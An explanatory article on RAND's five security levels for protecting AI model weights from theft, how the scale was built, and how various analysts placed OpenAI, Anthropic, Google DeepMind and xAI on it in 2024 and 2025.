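# Analysts' estimates of how well leading AI labs protect their model weights

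## What do the five security levels measure?

AI labs that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep each model as a set of files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Analysts commonly describe how well a lab guards against such theft using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation. The scale runs from security level 1 (SL1), which is protection against amateurs, to SL5, which is protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Analysts have since placed the leading labs at about SL2 or SL3, which is enough to stop many criminals but not a capable state.

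The files hold the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an answer. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with a running cost at the time of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who has the weights can skip the training data, the research and most of the computing. The thief also needs the model's architecture, its basic structure, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

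Theft also takes the model out of its developer's control. A lab can monitor how customers use a model and close the accounts of those who misuse it, but it can do neither when a thief runs the model on their own computers. Nevo and Dan Lahav, another of the RAND authors, explained in *The AI Security Landscape* (2025) that someone who holds the model can remove many of its trained safeguards fairly easily. Nor can a lab recall stolen weights. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024. States have a further motive for theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) considers a lab that is close to automating AI research. Much of the value of its best model lies in the research the model does inside the lab, and a rival state has strong reasons to acquire that ability or deny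 it to others.

RAND's scale covers only the copying of weights, not sabotage of a model or theft of a lab's source code or training data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also written for RAND, extends the approach to research ideas. It keeps the same five classes of attacker but gives ideas their own set of levels, so a lab could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

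### Five classes of attack, five levels

RAND defined each security level by the attacks it should stop. It sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and prior access available to the attackers. It then matched each class to the security level with the same number.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Size of one operation | Typical measures |
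|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; software updates within two weeks; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | OC2: individual professional hackers, and capable groups making a low-priority attempt | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys; a break-in test by an outside firm |
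| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access and few resources | A few central copies of the weights; interfaces that hinder copying; an insider-threat programme; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | OC4: most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of weights during use; four independent layers |
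| SL5 | OC5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; no one alone with the system; safeguards equal to those for top secret material; eight independent layers |

The definitions are worded more weakly at the higher levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks specified for its level, though from SL2 upwards the definitions usually limit this to "most" attacks. At SL5, it is enough that someone could plausibly claim the system thwarts most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

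The classes describe operations, and one country can run operations of several sizes. Nevo summarizes SL3 as broadly protecting against non-state attackers but not against states. That is fair, though a state's cheap, low-priority attempt may be no more dangerous than an OC2 or OC3 operation, and an SL3 system might well stop it. A lab should not rely on SL3 to stop an OC4 operation, and RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 of those a year.

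### How RAND built the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from AI labs, eight of whom worked in security, and six government specialists in information security. They used the interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they could find a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

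The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four are familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI software; eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical intrusion; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting agents as job candidates. Some of these attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

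Experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protection, and an attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when several more steps remain. The scores therefore don't measure the odds that a lab loses its model.

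Counting the scores in RAND's table shows how the threat grows from class to class:

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors with a score above 1 (out of 38) | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| Vectors with a score of 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |

RAND assigned defences against each attack vector to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that vector. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Side-channel attacks, in which a spy reads secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, score 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so defences against them start at SL4.

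An attack that scores 1 can still succeed, so the rule leaves some workable attacks without a dedicated defence. RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the odds that one gets through. If each of ten independent attempts has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent.

Most experts scored only a minority of the vectors, and the published figures roughly show the middle of their estimates rather than calculated averages. RAND then revised the lists of measures over several rounds of consultation, in which the experts disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower ones. By Nevo's count, the resulting lists contain 167 recommended measures across the five levels.

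### From SL2 to SL3

A lab at SL2 does ordinary corporate security thoroughly. It encrypts its weights, records every sensitive interaction with them, tests its staff with fake phishing emails, and has qualified people on call at all hours to respond to a breach. But the entire relevant development team can have access to the weights, and researchers can copy them between servers as long as the copies get the same protection. A lab could meet every SL2 requirement and still have little to stop an employee from stealing the weights, because RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2. RAND did warn that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

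SL3 adds insiders and organised crime to the threats a lab must defend against. A disgruntled researcher has access but little money, and a crime syndicate has the reverse, but RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment and because a hacker who takes over an employee's account looks much like an insider. Fourteen attack vectors rise above a score of 1 between OC2 and OC3, more than at any other step on the scale, and bribery and extortion both go from 1 to 4.

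The main response is to let people use the weights without being able to read them. RAND (2024) describes three ways of doing this in its detailed benchmarks:

- The lab gives staff only those functions that its security team has certified as hard to abuse. This is stricter than it sounds. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but an engineer who runs it often enough ends up with the whole model.
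- The lab lets researchers run whatever code they like, on a server with a cap on its output. One of RAND's examples is 400 kilobytes an hour, at which rate a terabyte would take about 285 years to leave.
- Engineers work freely on computers cut off from every network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

The cap on output needs a wide margin because a thief may accept a compressed copy or only part of the model. RAND advises labs to assume that the weights are a tenth of their size on disk or less, which cuts the 285 years to 28 or fewer. RAND also expects the method to fail if much smaller models become dangerous.

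SL3 also allows at most 100 people to run their own code under an output cap, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a key executive such as the head of information security. The lab runs background checks on every employee and rescreens those with access to the weights every six months. It hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives that team employee credentials so it can simulate an attack by an insider.

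These requirements make daily work harder. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gives users full access to the weights, and RAND says that workflows using such software satisfy none of its three options.

The last large addition at SL3 is a second independent security layer. RAND counts a layer as independent only if it should hold even after an attacker has completely defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the lab must treat the whole system as having failed. The second layer is needed because attackers at this level sometimes have a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about and for which no fix exists. The lab cannot patch such a flaw, but it can prevent that flaw alone from being enough for an attack to succeed.

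### From SL3 to SL4

Budgets grow tenfold from OC3 to OC4, compared with a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. OC4 operations also gain a state's legal cover, its spies and its ability to intercept communications. At this level, eight more attack vectors score above 1, including armed break-ins, side-channel attacks and placing trained agents as job candidates.

SL3 does not protect against every insider a state might use. The insider it is meant to stop is typically a disgruntled employee, or someone a criminal group has bribed or threatened. An agent whom an intelligence service has trained for years to pass a lab's hiring process belongs to OC4. At SL4, RAND adds a stricter programme for people with direct access to the weights, modelled on the US military's programme for staff who handle nuclear weapons, and recommends that labs also vet their investors.

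SL4's technical measures protect the weights at critical points with hardware instead of software. The lab keeps the weights in a physically separate setup and limits the data that can leave it, for example by using low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests limiting the total data leaving over all connections each year to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. The SL4 limit applies to everything that leaves the setup, and nobody can lift it by changing a program, whereas a cap on output at SL3 is one of several options and covers only some uses of the weights. Requests to the model pass through simple, specialised chips that cannot run arbitrary code. The lab also uses confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor, although RAND considered the versions available for AI chips in 2024 immature.

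The organisation has to change as well. RAND's figure for the security team rises from at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of staff if that is more, to about 100. At least ten of them should have hands-on experience with the kind of attacks that capable states mount. The team can veto product and network decisions. The number of independent security layers doubles to four, because a state may hold many zero-days at once. RAND doubted that a lab could do all this on a cloud provider's standard service.

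### Outcome and benchmark

"SL3" can refer to an outcome or a benchmark. As an outcome, it means that a system will probably stop OC3 attacks. As a benchmark, it means that the lab has put in place the measures on RAND's SL3 list, which RAND estimates are the minimum needed for that outcome. Each level's benchmark also includes every measure from the levels below it. The SL3 benchmark requires a working insider-threat programme, so a lab without one meets neither the SL3 nor the SL4 benchmark, even if it has built some SL4 hardware.

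A lab can match RAND's benchmark for a security level and still fail to stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. Different attack vectors are often separate routes to the same weights, so strong protection on one route does not make up for weak protection on another. RAND gives the example of a system with otherwise comprehensive security and one forgotten, poorly guarded copy of the model, which is all a thief needs. Conversely, a lab may stop the same attackers with measures that are not on RAND's list.

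RAND therefore cautions that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". No organisation certifies labs against them, and RAND offers them to inform security teams' own judgment. It sees them mainly as a diagnostic tool. A lab can compare its defences with the list to see whether it consistently falls short of what experts would expect at a given level or achieves the same protection by other means. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the caution in 2026.

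Both meanings apply to a system rather than to a company. RAND wrote the benchmarks with five settings in mind: training, research on trained models, the lab's own internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. The same weights may be used in several of these settings at once, with different protection in each. Saying that a lab "is at SL2" therefore gives one rating to settings that may be protected differently.

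The two meanings can also diverge over time. The benchmarks are fixed lists from 2024, and the feasibility scores behind them describe what attackers could do then. RAND marked seven of the 38 vectors, including social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific ones, as likely to change very quickly. In a later essay for IFP, a US think tank, the RAND team expected AI models to make attackers with less funding more dangerous. If a million dollars buys a stronger attack than it did in 2024, a lab with every SL3 measure still in place may no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

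## Did RAND say in 2024 that the labs were at SL2 to SL3?

No. RAND defined the levels in its 2024 report, but it did not assign one to any lab, or to the labs as a group, in the main chapters, detailed benchmarks or interview questions. It called judging which real systems meet the requirements "a challenging and even controversial task", because systems differ, experts disagree and the field keeps changing.

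RAND came closest to placing the labs near the end of its chapter on the levels. It wrote that many of the experts it consulted understood that many organisations, including some outside AI, had already put many of the listed measures in place, especially at the lower levels. This falls well short of placing the labs at SL2, because RAND was describing organisations in general, did not define "lower", and was reporting what experts believed rather than something it had checked. A lab with many of the SL2 measures may still not meet the SL2 benchmark, which requires all of them.

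Other passages imply that no lab had reached the top of the scale. SL5 was not yet achievable in 2024. SL4 requires an audit of the code in all hardware used on devices, and RAND saw a particularly large gap there for network cards and graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. It also doubted that popular machine learning platforms would pass SL4's software review without a very large effort. It suspected that many companies had not even considered the eight of the 38 attack vectors that matter only against OC4 and OC5.

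RAND was less direct about SL3. It noted that many existing workflows break the SL3 benchmark's rules on access, without saying whose workflows. It also warned in its preface that, if AI advanced quickly, sufficient security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be", but it did not say which security level that trajectory would reach.

### What the authors had to go on

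RAND had good access to people who knew the labs. The 14 current senior staff and four independent AI experts who had previously worked at leading labs made up 18 of its 32 interviewees. The rest came from government and the security industry, apart from two experts on insider threats.

RAND used this knowledge to build a scale. The published list of opening interview questions covers which attacks labs should worry about, which defences deserve priority and which are worth their cost. The question most closely related to the labs' actual security is which important attacks they have not sufficiently secured against or considered. No question on the list is about which measures a particular lab has in place or what level it has reached. The list is not a full record, since the interviewers varied their wording and followed up on answers. Lab staff may well have described their own defences,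 but if they did, RAND did not publish the answers lab by lab.

RAND was also still revising the benchmarks during these consultations, so anyone who tried to assign a lab a security level then would have been using an unfinished list.

An auditor starts with a fixed list of security measures, picks a system, and checks whether each measure exists and works. RAND does not mention inspecting any lab's systems in its account of its methods.

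In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an August 2024 podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nevo, the report's lead author, argued that nobody has a good way to establish from first principles that a system is secure. Nevo said one of the best available tests is to let a talented team try to steal the weights. If the result is meant to reassure a government or the public, the team must come from outside the company, because the company's own staff cannot credibly vouch for its security. By that standard, interviews with lab employees could not have established a lab's security level, however candid the employees were.

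### A stipulated SL1 and a hypothetical SL3

Two passages are easy to mistake for estimates of the labs' security level. The first is the assumption, in RAND's table of feasibility scores, that the target has SL1 protection. The target is an average technology company, which RAND specified so that all the experts would be answering the same question. When an attack consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND departed from SL1 and assumed that the target had that defence. If the SL1 assumption were a finding about the labs, it would put them below the usual figure of SL2 to SL3.

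The other passage comes from the talk Nevo gave with Dan Lahav in February 2025. Nevo was explaining how the scale could help policymakers who lack technical training. They could tell a lab that it is "at, for example, security level 3" and that they want it to move to SL5. SL3 was a hypothetical example, and Nevo did not suggest that any lab had reached it.

In the same talk, Lahav said that many labs were concerned about the cost of security measures and the effort of getting to SL3, SL4 or SL5. This suggests, if anything, a lower level, because labs already at SL3 would have had little reason to worry about the effort of reaching it.

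### What Nevo said about the labs

Nevo described the labs' actual practice in the 80,000 Hours interview, but did not assign it a security level and declined to discuss any specific company.

Nevo's first recommendation was to keep every copy of the weights in a managed system that controls who can use them, records each use and prevents simple copying. When the host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether the leading companies already did this, Nevo thought they were interested and working towards it but had not "comprehensively implemented" it.

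A lab's level depends on which part was missing, because the benchmarks require access logs from SL1 onwards but do not require labs to stop researchers from making extra copies until SL3. RAND's text is not quite consistent about copies, since its summary of SL2 describes centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems as critical, while its detailed SL2 list allows untracked copies on internal servers. The kind of lab Nevo described might therefore have met the SL2 benchmark but not SL3, or it might have met neither.

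Of everything Nevo said in the interview, the comments about access to the weights bear most directly on the labs' security level. Nevo told Rodriguez that hundreds of people had access even at the labs that seemed to take security most seriously. That number alone would not put a lab below SL3, because the SL3 benchmark limits how many people can run their own code on the weights or work with them directly, but sets no limit on staff who use only certified functions. But Nevo went on to recommend such restricted functions as something labs still needed to build for their own employees. That suggests that many of the hundreds could read the weights in full, in which case even the most careful labs missed the SL3 benchmark in mid-2024.

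Nevo used a rough calculation to show why the number of people with access matters. Suppose the head of a lab is 98 per cent confident that each of 50 employees would not steal the weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. With 300 people, the head would need to be about 99.7 per cent confident in each to get the same odds. Nevo called the estimate simplistic. It assumes that the employees decide independently and that each could take the weights alone, which SL3's restrictions are meant to make harder.

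Nevo's view of the underlying technology gives some reason to doubt that the labs fully met even SL2. Nevo said that machine learning infrastructure was "shockingly insecure" and fell some way short of even the software industry's ordinary standards. The chips' built-in software is usually not audited, and the makers of some widely used tools warn in their documentation against using them where security matters. Since SL2 consists mainly of applying the industry's best practices thoroughly, a lab that relied on such tools could have had gaps even at that level. However, Nevo was describing the field's shared tools, and a careful lab can put other defences around a weak one.

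One remark in the interview supports a more favourable reading. Rodriguez asked how much anyone can know about attackers' abilities. Nevo answered that the lower classes are well understood because tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks come to light every year. He added that capable companies can usually detect and stop them. Judged by outcome, a lab is at SL2 if it can stop most OC2 attacks. If the leading labs count as capable companies, they were probably at SL2 in that sense, even if they had not implemented every measure on the SL2 list. Nevo was talking about companies in general and did not draw this conclusion.

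In a February 2025 talk, Nevo complained that many of the report's warnings had not led to enough action. His two examples are weaker evidence than the 2024 remarks. One was OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had used distillation, which means training a model to imitate another model's answers. RAND counts distillation as an attack vector, but it is done through the public service, without access to the files that hold the weights. The other was a critical flaw in Meta's Llama Stack that let attackers run code on the server where the weights are stored. Llama Stack is software that Meta publishes for building on its Llama models, whose weights are available for download, so the flaw is little evidence of how well a lab protects weights it wants to keep secret.

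### RAND's 2026 study of research ideas

RAND came closer to placing labs in general at a security level in a study of research ideas, or "algorithmic insights", that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026. They write in the summary that the measures needed at the lower levels match industry best practices that most frontier AI developers "might already be implementing".

The word "might" makes this a guess about the labs, and it refers to the separate levels for protecting ideas. The authors say a lab must first protect its weights to an appropriate level and then add further measures for its ideas. They do not say which weight level goes with which level for ideas, so a reader cannot convert one into the other.

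Elsewhere in the summary, the authors describe levels 1 and 2 for ideas as basic hygiene that most organisations with sensitive AI techniques could implement quickly. They say labs can probably begin working today on level 3, which adds insider-threat programmes and divides networks into segments. These passages suggest that labs have much of levels 1 and 2 in place but have yet to implement most of level 3. This fits what Nevo said about weights in 2024, but it is not fully independent support because Nevo also co-wrote the 2026 study.

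The study again relied on expert opinion about attacks and defences. RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten in person and ten asynchronously, then conducted interviews and a targeted literature search. The workshop's three questions were what counts as an algorithmic insight, who could steal one, and which defences meaningfully reduce the risk. None concerned how well a given lab is protected. The expert input was also more than a year old when the study appeared.

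### Who can be credited with the figure

A reader could infer "SL2 to SL3" from RAND's material. The report associates the lower levels with measures that many organisations already have. RAND then urged labs in its newsletter to act right away to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights, set up insider-threat programmes, and hire outside teams to simulate relevant attackers. In the benchmarks, strict limits on access, insider-threat programmes and the more demanding kind of simulated attack all first appear at SL3. Someone who assumes that the labs have the basics, and sees RAND recommending SL3 measures as the next step, will naturally place them between the two levels.

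That is a reasonable inference, but it depends partly on the reader's own assumptions. RAND may recommend a measure because most labs lack it, because some labs lack it, or because labs have it only in a weak form. Others who introduced the work to new audiences also presented it as guidance. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, summarised the short version, *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*, as a framework that companies could implement. Lahav's security firm, Irregular, describes Nevo and colleagues' recommended benchmarks as preliminary. SecurityWeek, a trade publication that interviewed Nevo and Lahav, called the work a security framework.

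RAND created the scale but did not itself estimate that the labs were at SL2 to SL3. Its 2024 report gives fair grounds for thinking that no lab met the SL4 benchmark. Nevo's statements in the interview support a narrower claim than "SL2 to SL3", that even the most careful labs probably missed the SL3 benchmark in mid-2024. The case for SL2 as a minimum rests on general remarks about capable companies, and Nevo's comments on shared tools and scattered copies of the weights count against it. None of these statements supports placing a lab at SL3, and the reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Financial Times reported came only in 2026. Analysts who put the labs at SL2 or SL3 before then were making their own judgment using RAND's scale.

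## Where did other analysts place the labs in 2024 and 2025?

Most analysts who used RAND's scale in 2024 and 2025 put the leading US labs at SL2 or between SL2 and SL3. They usually offered this as a guess, sometimes in passing during a talk on another subject, and none reported inspecting a lab's systems. Those who named companies disagreed about which was most secure, and rated some labs well below the usual estimate.

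### Estimates for "most labs"

The earliest of these placements dates from February 2024, before the full RAND report came out. Jeffrey Ladish, executive director of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave a conference talk that month based partly on RAND's ten-page interim report. The text appeared about five months later on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). Ladish's "informed guess" was that most labs were between SL2 and SL3.

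Ladish guessed that the labs were fairly secure against most opportunists but not fully secure against well-resourced groups outside government, though this might vary quite a bit by company. Ladish thought they were not secure against even a moderately resourced state operation. As an example of an attacker that SL3 should stop, Ladish gave Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, many of them apparently teenagers, who had stolen source code from Microsoft and 71,000 employees' login details from Nvidia. They got into Nvidia by tricking people, without using any zero-days.

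Under a strict reading of RAND's definitions, a lab that fits Ladish's description is at SL2, because a lab at SL3 should stop most OC3 attacks. "Between SL2 and SL3" can therefore only mean SL2 with some progress towards SL3.

Ladish was one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team in 2022 and left the company that year. Ladish said that by early 2024 the team had a few dozen people and was due to double, but cautioned that these comments on Anthropic reflected an outsider's understanding. Conversations with Nevo and Lahav also influenced the talk, though Ladish stressed that the views in it were not theirs.

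The Forum's automatically generated summary of the post states that most AI labs are "only at Security Level 2-3". It leaves out that this was a guess and that companies might differ, so anyone who quotes it overstates Ladish's claim.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a similar estimate fifteen months later in *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published on 30 May 2025. Thiergart first warned that the labs' security levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. Some of the most advanced were "maybe" starting on parts of SL4, while others still seemed to be much lower. Thiergart did not say which labs were at which level.

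Thiergart also gave no basis for these levels. Later in the talk, Thiergart said some numbers were informal and came from dealings with the companies, but those were for the share of technical staff who are not US citizens. The task force had about 40 members from across the industry, so Thiergart, as its co-leader, probably had more contact with lab security teams than most outsiders. That is a reason to give the estimate some weight, but others still cannot check it.

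Thiergart also said in the talk that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though they would probably scale this back. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate, because RAND's SL2 list rules the practice out. Any lab that did this in May 2025 had not fully met the SL2 benchmark, whatever other measures it had in place. Thiergart may have had the weaker labs in mind. Similarly, a lab can be "starting" on SL4, for example by beginning a new hardware project, while it still lacks items from the SL3 list.

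### AI 2027's forecast

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows a fictional leading US lab called OpenBrain. Romeo Dean, a co-author who was completing a computer science degree at Harvard, assessed real companies in a supplement, *Security Forecast* (2025). He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 as of December 2024 and wrote that more established companies such as Google "might be" at level 3.

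Dean thought insiders were what held OpenAI and Anthropic back. Dean called them startups with noteworthy but early efforts to increase security, and assumed that around 1,000 of their employees could interact with the weights in their daily research. Dean gave no source for that number, but the conclusion would hold even if only 300 employees at a lab could run their own code on the weights, since that is still three times RAND's limit for SL3.

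Dean's levels differ slightly from RAND's, however. Dean split the scale into one set of levels for weights and another for research secrets. A lab reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal them in under two months. RAND requires only that a system can "likely" thwart most such attacks. A lab with an 80 per cent chance of stopping a crime syndicate, for example, might be at SL3 on RAND's scale but level 2 on Dean's. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore rank somewhat higher on RAND's scale than Dean placed them on his.

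Anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops informed several of Dean's forecasts. Dean presents results on questions such as whether a state would steal a leading US model before 2030, how much government help SL5 would take, and how likely it is that spies work at the labs. The results show strong agreement that a state would steal a model, which Dean reads as a sign that current security is far from stopping states. None of the results cover the level any lab had reached, so the specific placements rest on Dean's own reasoning.

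Dean expected little change in 2025. DeepSeek had brought openly available models closer to the best American ones, which made security less of a priority, and the labs gained more from letting many employees use the weights than from restricting access. Dean predicted that in 2026 the leading models would start to speed up AI research noticeably. This would make a lead over China more valuable and give US labs enough reason to reach level 3. Dean saw restricting the high-bandwidth connections out of their data centres as the main obstacle.

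The AI 2027 scenario follows the same schedule. In early 2026 OpenBrain is at RAND's SL2, which is typical of a fast-growing technology company of about 3,000 people. It reaches SL3 by the middle of the year, but China still steals its best model in early 2027. A footnote puts around 5 per cent of OpenBrain's staff, or about 150 people, on the security team while the lab is at SL2. That is enough to meet the staffing figure on RAND's SL3 list. According to the footnote, the lab is still at SL2 because there are many ways into such a company and because OpenBrain mostly stops the team from adopting policies that could slow research.

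Dean warned that many of the predictions were highly uncertain. The scenario describes its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 as better grounded than the later ones because they extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Dean had no comparable trend data for security. The predicted rise from level 2 to level 3 in 2026 is based on an argument about incentives, which assumes that a lab with a strong enough reason to improve its security can do so within months.

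### AI Lab Watch on the labs' own claims

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. This made the security of the weights more important, because a thief could switch off the safeguards that the labs were relying on. Zach Stein-Perlman examined the four companies' statements about weight security in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, published on 27 August 2025 by AI Lab Watch, a project that grades AI companies on safety. He thought SL3 was the right level for such models, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them.

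Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI's security was "slightly above SL2". OpenAI had said that it had sufficiently minimised the risks, but it had published nothing of substance about its security and had not said which attackers it thought it could stop. An earlier AI Lab Watch post described OpenAI's written standard for high-risk models, which Stein-Perlman found too vague to test, as sounding like "SL2 or slightly better". The August guess about OpenAI's actual security probably drew heavily on that reading.

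Google DeepMind said it had implemented the SL2 security that its own safety framework recommended. Stein-Perlman called this claim "totally credible", although DeepMind had not justified it, but considered SL2 inadequate for the models in question. In the 2025 essay for IFP, Nevo made a similar complaint about DeepMind's plans for dangerous models, noting that SL2 would not stop crime syndicates or insiders. Nevo did not say what level DeepMind had reached.

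xAI claimed much more. It said its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models, which is roughly what SL3 means. Stein-Perlman found this "very implausible". Few technology companies are that secure, and even Google did not claim to be. xAI had not demonstrated anything about its security, and there was little reason to expect it to do better than its competitors. Stein-Perlman also noted the irony that, on the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot, Grok.

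The comparison with other companies is the stronger part of this argument. A leak of conversations suggests carelessness, but a lab can guard its weights much more closely than its web pages. The case against xAI is that it made an unusual claim without offering evidence, which doesn't establish what security level it had reached.

Stein-Perlman did not assign Anthropic a security level. Anthropic said it was highly protected against most attackers, including organised crime groups and corporate spies, and Stein-Perlman thought that would be adequate if true. But Anthropic's standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman argued that this probably covered many people, and that outside attackers could often get in by hacking one of them. Anthropic had added the exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard, and Stein-Perlman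 presumed this was because it could not meet the old version. RAND's SL3 explicitly includes insiders, so a lab could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

No lab seems to have answered these judgments in public. None of the four companies replied to the post on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong. The only substantive objection came from a Forum reader and concerned OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. The labs' silence is weak evidence either way, because a lab that thought its placement was too low would have to reveal details of its defences to rebut it. AI Lab Watch also pointed out that a company cannot simply choose to demonstrate its level.

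### Lower estimates, and a refusal to estimate

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was much more pessimistic in June 2024. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, describes the labs as "barely able to defend against scriptkiddies", meaning amateurs who run attack tools that other people wrote. Aschenbrenner gave no security level, but this would be about SL1 on RAND's scale.

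Much of the chapter's evidence concerns research secrets, which are harder to protect than weights. Aschenbrenner says that thousands of people knew the most important secrets and that labs did hardly any background checks. A Google engineer stole AI code by pasting it into a notes application and uploading it as PDFs. This method would not work for weights because the file is far larger.

Aschenbrenner based his estimate of weight security mainly on Google DeepMind's safety framework, which had its own scale from 0 to 4. DeepMind placed itself at level 0, and Aschenbrenner took this as an admission that it had only "the most banal and basic measures", even though it perhaps had the best security of any lab. The framework described level 0 as industry-standard controls, including multifactor login and simulated attacks, and matched the next level up to roughly RAND's SL3. Level 0 therefore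 covered everything below about SL3, including a solid SL2. DeepMind's rating fits the more common estimates at least as well as it fits Aschenbrenner's.

*When the world's at stake*, a commentary published by War on the Rocks in August 2025, similarly called the leading labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". The investor Marc Andreessen had used the same phrase in a passage that Aschenbrenner quoted in 2024, so it was not a new finding. The commentary's newer material came from an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI and included descriptions of cheap attacks that could disable a data centre. Such attacks are sabotage, which RAND's scale does not measure.

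In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), published the day after Stein-Perlman's post, Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney wrote that it was impossible to say exactly which level each company was at. The only level they reported came from Google, whose Gemini 2.5 documentation described alignment with RAND's SL2. They also noted that a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government had broken into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and that a US government employee had accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's models in July 2025. As they describe them, neither case involved copying weights.

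The table sets out who said what, with Dean's levels marked as Dean's because they use a different definition.

| Analyst and date | Labs | Placement | Stated basis | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024 | Most labs | Between SL2 and SL3 | None for the level itself; past work at Anthropic, talks with RAND's authors | "Informed guess"; may vary by company |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Leading US labs | No RAND level; barely stop amateurs | DeepMind's framework, a theft at Google, lax handling of secrets | No hedge |
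| Dean, April 2025, on December 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Dean's level 2 | Assumed access for about 1,000 staff | Expectation; high uncertainty overall |
| Dean, April 2025, on December 2024 | Google | Dean's level 3 | More established company | "Might be" |
| AI 2027, April 2025, on 2026 | Fictional leading lab | SL2 early in the year, SL3 by the middle | Growing incentives | Authors' best guess |
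| Thiergart, May 2025 | Most frontier labs | Finishing SL2, moving to SL3 | None | "My estimation" |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | The most advanced; some others | Starting on SL4; much lower | None | "Maybe"; "seem" |
| AI Lab Watch, August 2025 | OpenAI | Slightly above SL2 | OpenAI's public statements | "My guess" |
| AI Lab Watch, August 2025 | Google DeepMind | SL2 | DeepMind's own claim | "Totally credible" |
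| AI Lab Watch, August 2025 | xAI | No level; rejects claim to stop non-state attackers | Lack of evidence, comparison with other companies | "Very implausible" |
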